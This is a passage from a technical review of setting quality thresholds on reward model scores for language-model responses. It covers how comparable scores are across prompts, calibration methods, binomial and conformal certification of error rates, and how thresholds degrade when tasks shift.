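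Tests of pairwise accuracy miss some of this problem. For 57 of the 378 prompts, all four responses had the same rating, so no pair had a winner to count toward accuracy. Pooled selection still involves deciding whether to keep these responses. When the researchers chose among nine scorers by the quality of their pooled selections instead of by accuracy, the chosen scorer selected responses rated 0.04 points higher on new prompts. The advantage disappeared when they dropped the 57 prompts.

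However, selecting better-rated data doesn't guarantee better training. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with raw or centered scores, and two judges found no difference between the results.

### Prompts that differ in score but not in rating

Average answer quality differs between prompts in HelpSteer, so the offsets could track real differences. In its successor, HelpSteer2, average ratings hardly differ between prompts, but average reward model scores do.

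| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between prompts, human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Share of variance between prompts, six core reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

The share can fall slightly below zero because the estimate corrects for chance differences between averages of only a few responses. On HelpSteer2's much larger training set, the human share was 0.02, so the near-zero value isn't due to a small sample.

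Noise in single ratings explains part of the gap on HelpSteer. It adds variance within prompts, which lowers the between-prompt share of variance in human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski corrected for this noise and estimated the human share at between 0.32 and 0.55. The same correction can't raise a share of zero to 0.34.

To see how large the discrepancy is, they converted the scores to the rating scale with a linear formula. On HelpSteer2, the variance of the prompt averages was 0.13 to 0.19, which is a standard deviation of about 0.4 rating points. If the raters are right that prompts don't differ, two equally good answers to different prompts can easily score half a rating point apart.

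But the raters may be wrong. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt in sequence, which could have encouraged them to grade the responses against each other. The helpfulness ratings of two responses to the same prompt had a slight negative correlation (−0.08), which is consistent with a good first answer making the second look worse. The two datasets also differ in who rated the responses and which models wrote them, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Some of the apparent error in the reward model scores may therefore reflect real differences in quality that the ratings missed.

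Prompt length also affects the score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts at the median length, all 17 scorers they checked scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, well within chance. If the human ratings are accurate, answers to long prompts must be better than answers to short ones to pass a fixed threshold.

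Paraphrasing the prompt tests the scores without relying on raters, because a response should answer the paraphrase about as well as the original. Over three paraphrases per prompt, the scores of the six core models moved by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. The prompt averages varied much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on the same scale, so wording alone doesn't explain the differences between prompts. A response close to the threshold could still pass with one phrasing and fail with another.

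Much of the clustering comes from the responses themselves, since answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a style. When the researchers replaced every prompt in HelpSteer with one fixed instruction, the between-prompt share of score variance for the core models was still 0.47 to 0.79. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, which had been 0.40 to 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Scores can therefore cluster by prompt even when prompt averages have little or no correlation with human ratings, so high variance between prompts doesn't show that scores are comparable across prompts.

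A prompt's average score is partly predictable before anyone has written an answer. Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2026) predict it from a numerical representation of the prompt to decide which language model should answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explained 7% to 31% of the variation in average scores on HelpSteer2 with a similar method. Subtracting the predicted average as a correction could remove real differences in quality, because the prediction alone can't show whether a low average comes from bad answers to hard prompts or from a reward model that scores the topic low regardless of answer quality. When the researchers used the ratings on half of the HelpSteer prompts to decide how much of the reference average to subtract, the best amount was nearly always zero.

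### Training with and without the prompt's average

Reward models that learned from ratings have a reason to get the prompt averages right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this helps by changing only that part of the training. For one prompt with n responses, let e_j be the score of response j minus its human rating. The usual squared error splits into two terms:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

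Here ē is the average error, r̄ is the average score and h̄ is the average rating. The first term penalizes wrong differences between scores within the prompt, and the second penalizes a wrong overall level. If the ratings are 3 and 1 and the scores are 5 and 3, the first term is zero and the second is 4.

The researchers trained one group of models on the full loss. For a second group, they set the level target to the average rating of another, randomly assigned prompt. They trained a third group without the second term, so nothing in the loss fixed the offset. All the models started from Qwen3 at one of two sizes and saw the same responses to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The researchers repeated each training run five times with different random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping the top 30%.

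| Target for the prompt's average | Average rating selected, 1.7B | Pairwise accuracy, 1.7B | Average rating selected, 0.6B | Pairwise accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| From another prompt | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The correct averages improved selection by about 0.1 points with every seed and at both sizes. The models with no target for the average had the highest pairwise accuracy at both sizes, but they selected worse responses than the models with the correct target. A developer who relied on pairwise accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong model for selecting responses.

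In a second version, the models learned from 6,667 pairs of HelpSteer2 responses, and the researchers tested them on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those an ordinary Bradley–Terry model selected. Theory leaves open whether a network can learn sensible offsets without any training signal for them, and a smaller part of this experiment helps with that question. When models had no target for the average, the responses they selected were rated 3.18, but this fell to 3.02 after the researchers subtracted the reference averages. These models had learned useful offsets by generalizing from differences within prompts, though the offsets were less useful than those of models trained on the correct averages.

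### One cutoff on two datasets

All of these experiments fix the share of responses to keep, so the cutoff score can differ between pools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a test with the cutoff fixed in advance. They split the HelpSteer prompts into two halves, found the score that about 30% of the responses in one half reached, and applied it unchanged to the other half and to HelpSteer2. The selective error is the share of accepted responses that are low-rated, meaning they have a helpfulness rating below 2.

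Each cell in the table has two figures, the first for the cutoff set on one half of HelpSteer and the second for the cutoff set on the other.

| Reward model | Coverage, other half | Coverage, HelpSteer2 | Error where the cutoff was set | Error, other half | Error, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 25.7%, 32.9% | 46.0%, 48.8% | 0.4%, 2.2% | 2.6%, 0.4% | 4.0%, 4.9% |
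| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 30.2%, 29.5% | 32.6%, 32.2% | 0.9%, 3.1% | 3.1%, 0.9% | 3.5%, 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 29.9%, 30.9% | 49.1%, 49.5% | 0.4%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 0.4% | 6.7%, 6.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 26.2%, 34.5% | 53.5%, 57.3% | 0.4%, 1.8% | 1.5%, 0.4% | 4.5%, 4.4% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 27.4%, 32.0% | 57.5%, 60.4% | 1.3%, 2.2% | 2.4%, 1.2% | 3.4%, 3.8% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 29.0%, 33.6% | 54.4%, 57.0% | 0.4%, 1.7% | 1.8%, 0.4% | 8.0%, 8.5% |

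Within HelpSteer, cutoffs set on one half of the data worked fairly well on the other. Coverage stayed between 26% and 35%, and the changes in error look like chance differences between the halves. For every model, one half had more low-rated responses near the top, so applying the other half's cutoff to it raised the error, and doing the reverse lowered it.

On HelpSteer2, five of the six models accepted between 46% and 60% of the responses instead of about 30%. The higher rates could be correct, since more responses should pass if more of them are good. The accepted responses had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as on the half where the researchers had set the cutoff. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the threshold still marked the same level of quality.

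The selective error is less reassuring. For four of the six models it stayed within five percentage points of its starting value, but the starting values were only 0.4% to 3.1%, so a five-point increase is large by comparison. At one cutoff, the error of DPA-Mistral-7B rose twentyfold, from 0.4% to 8.0%. A developer who had promised an error below 10% would have kept the promise with every model and cutoff, but one who had promised 3% would have broken it at all twelve cutoffs on HelpSteer2.

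The low starting values are also imprecise. Each half contains about 190 prompts, so a cutoff accepted about 230 responses, and an error rate of 0.4% represents just one low-rated response. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. Part of the increase on HelpSteer2 may therefore come from starting estimates that were too low, but this can't account for rates of 7% or 8%.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted a second threshold meant to limit the risk of low-rated responses. In every row of their results, it accepted the same share of responses as the 30% cutoff, so it adds little independent evidence. The experiment doesn't show how a threshold fitted to a different error target would behave.

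Learning from ratings didn't make the cutoff more stable. The three models that learned from ratings had the largest shifts in coverage, and one of them, DPA-Mistral-7B, had the largest increase in error. The model whose coverage barely moved, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, learned from comparisons. It also had the smallest increase in error, averaged over its two cutoffs, but its training data included HelpSteer2, which may have helped. With only six models, trained on very different data, the experiment can't show which method is best. It does count against the idea that a reward model's cutoff must transfer just because its loss fixes the offset. Ratings fix the offset on the training prompts, but on other prompts it still depends on how the network generalizes.

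The comparison also depends on a rating of 2 meaning the same in both datasets. If HelpSteer2's annotators were stricter, the error would rise even if the accepted responses were equally good. A developer faces the same uncertainty when one team of raters sets the threshold and another checks it later.

### Reactions from users and split opinions

WildReward, the reward model trained on users' reactions to single responses, is an attempt to make scores comparable across prompts from the start. Peng and colleagues argue that one threshold could then filter out unacceptable responses to any prompt. They tested this on 948 cases from conversations held out of training, each with a response that the user had received well or badly. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response scores higher than a randomly chosen badly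 received one. Since the two responses usually answer different prompts, the AUC measures ranking across prompts. Frick and colleagues also used a version of AUC, but theirs rescaled the scores for each prompt, while this one does not.

WildReward did clearly better than the Bradley–Terry models in the test, partly because its training labels and the test labels were made in the same way. A language model produced both by classifying the user's next message, and both came from the same collection of conversations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment is a more independent check. On HelpSteer, WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, in the middle of the range for the six core models, and it lost 0.17 points when the researchers subtracted the reference averages. WildReward's scores were more comparable across prompts when judged by users' reactions, but it didn't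 select better responses when judged by annotators' ratings. Even a good AUC wouldn't determine the error at a threshold, because that error also depends on how common bad responses are.

Responses of equal quality can also get unequal scores when people disagree about what is good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each example was judged by 25 people, enough to distinguish a response that everyone finds decent from one that some people love and others dislike. Reward models and prompted judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even though overall quality was comparable.

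Because of such mismatches, a threshold would accept some responses and reject others that people rate equally on average. More accurate offsets wouldn't help, because the problem can arise between two answers to the same prompt. The average rating may also be the wrong standard. If half of the annotators give a poem the top rating and half give it the lowest, someone has to decide whether the poem counts as good before anyone can measure the error.

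### What a dependable threshold needs beyond comparability

Scores are partly comparable across prompts if higher scores tend to mean higher quality. This is enough to beat random selection, and most of the reward models in these experiments achieved it. A dependable threshold must also keep the error among accepted responses below its target on the kinds of prompt it will be used for. A simple calculation shows that scores can meet the first condition and still fall far short of the second.

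In a hypothetical example, 80% of the responses to each of two types of prompt, A and B, are good. On type A, good responses have an average score of 1 and bad ones an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. On type B, every score is 1 point higher, although the responses are no better. The threshold is 0.5.

| Prompts | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Selective error |
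|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 69% | 7% | 2.4% |
| Type B | 93% | 31% | 7.6% |
| Half of each | 81% | 19% | 5.5% |

The AUC over the mixed pool is 0.90, only slightly below the 0.92 that the same scores would reach without the offset, so a test of ranking across prompts would barely detect the offset. The threshold would meet a 6% error target on the mixture but miss it on type B. If users' questions shifted towards type B, the overall error would also exceed the target.

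Even with a nonzero offset, the developer could set a higher threshold that meets the target on type B, but it would accept fewer good responses to type A. Finding that threshold requires quality labels for both types, with enough of them among the accepted responses to measure a small error rate. Someone also has to identify the types. Prompt length is one possible way to distinguish them, since answers to long prompts score lower on HelpSteer2, but scores may also depend on the prompt in ways that nobody has thought to check.

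## Setting a threshold with labelled data and a guarantee

A threshold on a score can be meaningful even if the score has no natural scale, because quality labels can show how many of the responses above the threshold are bad. Labels are expensive, so the developer needs to know how many are needed to support a claim about the error rate, and what that claim covers.

### Turning a score into a probability

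Platt scaling, which Peng and colleagues applied to the gaps between scores, also works on the score s of a single response. It fits a logistic curve to the quality labels:

P(good | s) = σ( a · s + b )

The computer chooses a and b to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Doubling all the scores would halve the fitted a, and adding 10 to all of them would change b to compensate. The probabilities would stay the same, so the arbitrary scale and origin of the scores don't matter. For prompts of type A in the earlier example, where 80% of responses are good and the average scores of good and bad ones are 1 and −1, the correct curve is σ(2s + 1.39). It gives a response with a score of 0.5 a 92% chance of being good.

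Real data may not follow a logistic curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being good. It sorts the labelled responses by score and labels good ones 1 and bad ones 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps averaging neighbouring blocks until the values never fall. If eight responses have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 from lowest to highest score, the lowest gets 0, the next three get 1/3, the next three get 2/3 and the highest gets 1. That last value depends on a single label, which is why isotonic regression usually needs more data than Platt scaling.

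Both methods attach a probability to each score and keep the scores in the same order, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates. They therefore don't make a reward model better at separating good responses from bad ones.

Offsets that differ between prompts also remain. On type B, where equally good responses score 1 point higher, a response that scores 0.5 has only a 60% chance of being good, compared with 80% on an equal mixture of the two types. A curve fitted to the mixture is correct on average but wrong for both types. A developer who can tell the types apart could fit a separate curve for each.

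The fitted probabilities are only estimates, so a guarantee has to account for sampling error. If a developer picks the threshold at which the estimated error among accepted responses is exactly 10%, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the true error will exceed 10% about half the time.

### One threshold, fixed before seeing the labels

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance, and k of the labelled responses pass it, of which e are bad. If the labelled responses are independent draws from the stream the threshold will face, e follows a binomial distribution, in which each accepted response is bad with a probability equal to the true selective error. The developer works out how likely so few bad responses would be if that error were exactly the target α, and issues a certificate if

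P( Bin(k, α) ≤ e ) ≤ δ

Here Bin(k, α) is the number of bad responses among k when each is bad with probability α, and δ is the developer's tolerated chance of issuing a wrong certificate. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. The earlier limit of 12% for 60 bad responses among 620 comes from the same calculation.

If none of the accepted responses is bad, the condition becomes (1 − α)^k ≤ δ, which gives the smallest sample that can ever produce a certificate:

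k ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

For a target error of 10% and a failure probability of 10%, the developer needs at least 22 accepted cases without an error, because ln(10) / −ln(0.9) is 21.9.

The failure probability comes from the random draw of the labelled sample. If many developers each drew their own sample to test a threshold whose true error is above 10%, at most about one in ten would wrongly certify it. The error is an average over all future responses that pass the threshold.

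### The cost of searching

Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they want to try several. Every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, as in Zang and colleagues' audit. If 20 candidates all had a true error slightly above the target and their results were independent, at least one would pass by luck in up to 88% of samples. Real thresholds accept many of the same responses, which lowers this figure, but it can still be far above the 10% limit for a single test.

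The Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at a level of 0.5%, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most 20 · 0.5%, or 10%. The minimum sample rises to ln(200) / −ln(0.9), or 50.3, so the developer needs 51 accepted cases without an error. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calls this minimum the certification floor. Every error among the accepted cases raises it further:

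| Bad responses among those accepted | Accepted cases needed, one fixed threshold | Accepted cases needed, 20 candidate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 |

If 5% of accepted cases are bad, which is half the target rate, a search over 20 candidate thresholds needs about 195 accepted cases. The number of labels needed is larger because only some labelled responses are accepted. For example, a threshold that accepts 30% of responses needs about 170 labels to yield 51 accepted cases.

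Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 20 rules for accepting answers to mathematics problems, with a target error of 0.5%, on 15 splits of their data. Without a correction, they could certify a rule on every split, but some of these rules exceeded the target error on the test data. With the Bonferroni correction, they could certify a rule on only a third of the splits, and none of these rules exceeded the target.

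Learn-then-Test, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, generalizes this procedure. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error exceeds the target, using any correction that limits the chance of even one false rejection. The developer may then use any threshold for which this hypothesis is rejected, typically the one with the highest coverage.

One such correction, fixed-sequence testing, tests each candidate at the full δ of 10% instead of dividing δ among them. The developer fixes the order of the candidates in advance and stops at the first failure. A candidate can be wrongly certified only if the first one in the order whose true error exceeds the target passes its test, which happens with probability at most 10%. This holds even if the error doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises.

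Another option, used in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and certify it on a second. The certificate then needs only 22 accepted cases, but the developer can't certify the threshold with the labels used to choose it.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection gives a guarantee about a batch of new responses rather than about a fixed threshold. Gui, Jin and Ren applied it to language models in *Conformal Alignment* (2024). They train a model to predict whether a response meets a chosen standard, then use labelled responses to decide which new ones to accept.

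For a new response with score s_j, the developer compares the score with those of the n₀ bad responses in the labelled sample:

p_j = (1 + number of bad labelled responses scoring s_j or higher) / (n₀ + 1)

A small p_j means that few bad responses score as high as response j. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zang and colleagues used in their audit, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest of the m values is at most α · r / m, and the developer accepts the r responses with the smallest values. On average over draws of the labelled sample and the new batch together, at most a share α of the accepted responses is bad, but an individual batch can be worse. The cutoff also depends on the rest of the batch, so the same response could pass in one batch and fail in another.

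With few bad responses in the labelled sample, conformal selection often accepts nothing. If n₀ is 25, the smallest possible p_j is 1/26. For a target of 10%, r / m must be at least 10/26, so the procedure accepts at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing. Balaji points out that a more accurate language model makes conformal selection harder to use, because it supplies fewer bad responses. In experiments with seven language models, conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average. Six of the models supplied only 6 to 24 errors on average. The seventh, the least accurate, supplied 108, and with it the method accepted something in 79% to 99% of trials, depending on the score.

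The methods differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | Result | Randomness behind the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | An estimated chance that a response with a given score is good | No guarantee for a finite sample |
| Binomial test of one fixed threshold | Selective error at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ | The draw of the labelled sample |
| Learn-then-Test over several thresholds | Selective error of the chosen threshold at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ | The draw of the labelled sample |
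| Conformal selection | Expected share of bad responses among those accepted at most α | The labelled sample and the new batch together |

### Averages that hide bad groups

All of these methods control an average over prompts. In the example with types A and B, a certificate for 6% error would be correct for the equal mixture, but users who ask only type B questions would see 7.6%.

The developer can certify each group separately, but this takes more labels. For two groups, one fixed threshold and a 10% chance that either certificate is wrong, each group needs ln(20) / −ln(0.9), rounded up to 29, accepted cases without an error. The total is 58, compared with 22 to certify only the average across groups.

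Wagner set separate limits for two kinds of mistake by a question-answering model: giving a wrong answer to an answerable question, and answering a question that has no answer. The model's confidence in its answer barely distinguished the two. Wagner therefore added a second score, computed from the model's hidden states, that estimates whether the question is answerable, and set a threshold on each.

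The limits allowed the system to release at most 15% of its answers to unanswerable questions and at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones. Both limits apply to the share of bad cases released, not to selective error. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds met both limits and released 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence. This comparison is imprecise because it uses only 16 correct answers. The 50% limit is loose partly because each certification set contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers to answerable questions.

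### What a few dozen labels can certify

Balaji studied how often a certificate is available when labels are scarce, using about 37,000 graded written-out solutions from seven open language models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The certification experiments used grade-school mathematics problems. The scores came from small classifiers rather than preference reward models. These classifiers were trained to predict correctness from features such as the language model's token probabilities or hidden states.

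Each model had 67 to 158 labelled problems, with one solution per problem, for choosing among up to 20 thresholds. Accepting every solution gives the model's overall error rate, so a useful target must be lower. With a target of three-quarters of the overall error rate, the standard binomial procedure certified a threshold in at most 10% of repeated draws for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. Average coverage was 5%, counting draws without a certified threshold as zero.

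The results for Qwen3-8B show why. The model got about 9% of the problems wrong, so a calibration set of 74 problems contained about seven errors. To certify even a 9% error rate, the procedure needed at least 58 accepted cases with no errors. So a score only slightly better than chance would have had to place all the errors among the 16 lowest-scoring solutions. A 5% target requires at least 104 accepted cases with no errors, which is more than the whole calibration set for four of the seven models.

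A tighter bound would not help. For right-or-wrong labels, the exact binomial test is the most powerful test of its kind that doesn't add artificial randomness. Balaji tried two alternatives, and neither gave higher coverage on any of the 21 combinations.

### Valid procedures with mostly wrong certificates

A procedure is valid if it issues a wrong certificate in at most a share δ of all draws of the labelled sample. Draws in which it issues nothing count as successes. A developer acts only on the certificates that do get issued, and for these the guarantee is weaker:

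P(wrong | issued) ≤ min( 1, δ / P(issued) )

A certificate can be wrong only if the procedure issues it, so the probability that the procedure issues a wrong certificate is at most δ. The probability that a certificate is wrong, given that it was issued, is therefore at most δ divided by the probability of issuing one. If δ is 10% and the procedure issues certificates in 5% of draws, every one of them could be wrong. A developer could even ignore the labels, certify everything with a probability of 10% and otherwise certify nothing. This procedure is formally valid, but if the overall error exceeds the target, every certificate it issues is wrong.

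Real test sets are too small to show whether a particular certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with known error rates. Scores for good and bad responses were normally distributed with different averages. The table gives some results, each from 20,000 simulated calibration sets with δ at 10%.

| Overall error | AUC of the score | Labelled cases | Target error | Draws with a certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
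|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

The last row comes from about 70 certificates, about 50 of which were wrong. These wrong certificates make up about 0.25% of all 20,000 draws, far below the permitted 10%.

So many certificates were wrong because they could come only from thresholds that barely met the target or missed it, and only after an unusually lucky draw. With 20 candidates and a target of 11%, the procedure needs at least 46 of the 78 cases (59%) to be accepted, even if none of those is an error. In this simulated population, the true error among the top 60% of responses is already about 11%, and it rises if the threshold accepts more.

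The wrong certificates in this setting typically missed the target by a small margin, with a median true error of about 12.2% instead of 11%. The bound also describes the worst case, and actual results can be much better. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits per model. With Gemma 2 2B, 18 splits yielded a certificate, so the bound would allow 56% of them to be wrong, but at most one exceeded the wrong-answer limit on the test data. This is only mild reassurance, because the splits reused the same questions and the test sets were small.

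A developer should therefore report how often the procedure would issue a certificate. Balaji estimates this by simulation before anyone labels the calibration data. The estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average at the three-quarters target, but they ranked the 21 combinations fairly well.

### Starting the search at the minimum sample

Fixed-sequence testing seems to avoid the cost of searching, but it fails if it starts with too strict a threshold. If the first candidate accepts only nine labelled cases, even nine good ones can't certify an error below 23%, so for any lower target the search stops at once. Balaji proposes FS-floor, a procedure that starts where a certificate is possible:

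1. Use the training data to fix a list of thresholds that accept about 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 100% of responses.
2. Calculate the minimum sample for a single threshold, which is 22 for a target and failure probability of 10%, and multiply it by a constant between 1 and 4. A simulation picks the constant before anyone sees the calibration labels.
3. Start with the strictest threshold that should accept at least this many calibration cases, and test it at the full δ.
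4. Move to looser thresholds until one fails, and keep the last one that passed.

With 150 labelled cases and a constant of 2, the search would start at a threshold that accepts about 45 cases, which allows one error. Starting at a threshold that accepts 22 cases would allow none.

FS-floor had higher coverage than the Bonferroni procedure for all 21 combinations of model and score. With the three-quarters target, average coverage rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of draws with a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. In the simulations, FS-floor issued wrong certificates in at most 5.5% of all draws. But it still doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the certificates it issues, and in the four settings where it issued them most often, 6% to 11% were wrong.

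### Targets that even a perfect score can't reach cheaply

If 30% of responses are bad and the target is 10%, the threshold must reject some responses however good the score is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the overall error, α the target and p the share of responses accepted. At most αp of all responses can be accepted and bad, and at most 1 − p can be rejected and bad, so

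μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With 700 good and 300 bad responses and a target error of 10% among accepted responses, the threshold must reject at least 22.2% of all responses. Even a perfect score could accept only 77 bad responses alongside all 700 good ones, for an error of 9.9%. More labels or a tighter bound can't lower this minimum rejection rate, so developers should estimate the share of bad responses before paying for a large calibration set.

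Kotte tested 716 configurations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets between 5% and 20%. The tasks were extracting names and structured data, answering questions, and classifying. The scores measured confidence, for example by the agreement between several sampled answers, so they didn't come from reward models either. Using three different bounds, Kotte certified 51, 72 and 80 configurations (7% to 11% of the total). On the main random split, none of the certified configurations exceeded its target on test data.

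Base error accounts for much of the difference between tasks. The models' error averaged only 3% on extracting structured data, and Kotte could certify that task without rejecting anything. On one set of factual questions the models were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require rejecting at least 78% of the answers, and no configuration passed even at a 20% target. At a 40% target, the best bound certified 13% of the question-answering configurations and 28% of those for extracting names.

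Some of the failures may come from the procedure rather than the task. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it is a fixed-sequence test of thresholds. Balaji notes that standard conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to selective error, because that error can rise or fall as the threshold rises. Kotte's search starts with the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 cases. If that threshold accepts exactly 20 and none is bad, the simplest of the three bounds still puts the upper limit on the error at 27%, so the search stops at the first step for every target up to 20%. Starting later in the sequence, as FS-floor does, might have certified more configurations.

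### How reward models did as scorers

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues compared several scorers on 2,326 answers, including 99 wrong ones, to competition mathematics problems. Three of the scorers were reward models trained to predict correctness: two process reward models, which rate each step of a solution, and one outcome reward model, which rates the whole solution. None was a pairwise preference model.

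PriceCheck, the method Lee and colleagues propose, has a language model solve the problem again several times instead of scoring the answer. It accepts the original answer if enough of the new solutions agree with it, for example all three. The researchers tested 23 such rules, and up to 24 thresholds for each scorer, on 15 splits of the data. The target was an error of 1.5% with 95% confidence. In the table, splits without a certificate count as zero coverage, and the last column compares the methods when each accepts as many answers as PriceCheck did.

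| Scorer | AUC | Splits with a certificate | Average coverage | Error at PriceCheck's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck | No single score | 15 | 76% | 0.4% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 15 | 72% | 0.6% |
| Process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.89 | 15 | 67% | 0.9% |
| Process reward model, Math-Shepherd | 0.81 | 2 | 8% | 1.6% |
| Outcome reward model, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.81 | 2 | 8% | 1.9% |
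| Average log-probability of the solution | 0.71 | 0 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Probability that the answer is correct, as stated by the generator | 0.56 | 0 | 0% | 3.5% |

The best reward model did nearly as well as the prompted judge, but the other two were almost useless at this target. Even an AUC of 0.81 supported a certificate on only 2 of 15 splits. A small loss in ranking quality can eliminate nearly all the coverage, because a few wrong answers near the top raise the number of labels required above the number available.

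Much of PriceCheck's advantage comes from solving the problem again. When Lee and colleagues used only the share of three new solutions that agreed with the answer, coverage was 72%. This check works for problems with a definite final answer, but it may not work for requests for advice, where two good replies may have little in common.

The certificates are also less certain than they appear, because the binomial test assumes that answers are independent. The data contain almost five answers per problem, and if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so the test overstates the evidence. At matched coverage, it gave an upper limit of 1.4% on the error of the Qwen2.5 process reward model. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the limit rose to 2.1%, above the target. For the rule that all three new solutions must agree, the limit rose from 0.5% to 1.2%.

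With only one answer per problem in the calibration set, the Bonferroni procedure issued no certificates in 300 trials because the sample was too small. For 23 rules, a target error rate of 1.5% and 95% confidence, the minimum-sample formula requires 406 accepted problems without an error, and the whole dataset has only 492 problems.

### What a poor score costs

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. If the score were pure noise, every threshold would have the same true error as accepting everything. With an overall error of 16% and a target of 12%, no threshold would meet the target. A valid procedure would then issue a wrong certificate in at most 10% of draws and return no threshold in the rest.

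A poor score reduces coverage. Balaji simulated this case for scores of different quality, with an overall error of 16% and a target of 12%. With an AUC of 0.76, FS-floor issued a certificate in most draws once it had about 200 labelled cases, and it accepted half of the responses with about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, it did not accept half even with 3,000 labels.

The binomial argument doesn't depend on how the scorer was trained, so it should also apply to preference reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on one half of HelpSteer. On the other half, it accepted about 194 responses, of which about 5 were low-rated. If the responses were independent, the cutoff would pass a test for at most 5% low-rated responses among those accepted, at a failure probability of 10%. But the data contain four responses per prompt, so the responses aren't independent.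 A sound test would use one response per prompt and would therefore need more prompts.

The certificate also depends on accurate labels. If annotators miss a third of the bad responses, a certified error rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%. The labelled cases must also be exchangeable with later ones, which follows from the binomial test's assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same stream. Even if the reward model and threshold stay the same, this condition can fail when a new type of prompt appears or when the language model learns to produce responses that score higher.

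## What happens to a threshold when the task changes or the score is optimized

A developer sets a threshold using labelled responses from one language model on one kind of task. Later, users bring new tasks, and engineers use the same score to pick responses or train the language model. Either change can raise selective error well above its certified level, even though the reward model and threshold stay the same.

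### A harder task

The gate in the first example accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, so its selective error depends on what share of responses are good. If users start asking harder questions and that share falls from 70% to 40%, the error rises from 9.7% to 27.3%, even though the score separates good responses from bad ones as well as before.

The gate accepts good responses four times as often as bad ones, so it divides the odds of a bad response by four. Those odds fall from 300:700 to 60:560 on the original task, and from 600:400 to 120:320 on the harder one. To bring the share of bad responses among those accepted back to 9.7% on the harder task, the developer would need a threshold that accepts good responses 14 times as often as bad ones.

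If only the share of good responses has changed, the developer can detect the change without new labels. Coverage falls from 62% to 44%, and solving 0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.44 gives a share of good responses, g, of 40%. This method fails if the acceptance rates change too. If the new task's bad responses are more convincing and the gate accepts 50% of them, coverage is 0.8 · 40% + 0.5 · 60%, or 62%, the same as on the original task, but the selective error is 48%.

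In a test on real tasks, Balaji applied the correctness classifiers and thresholds from the grade-school mathematics problems, unchanged, to the same language models' answers to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The target for selective error, the error rate among accepted answers, was each model's overall error rate on the mathematics problems. Selective error exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and scorer where the model's overall error on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where overall error was below it.

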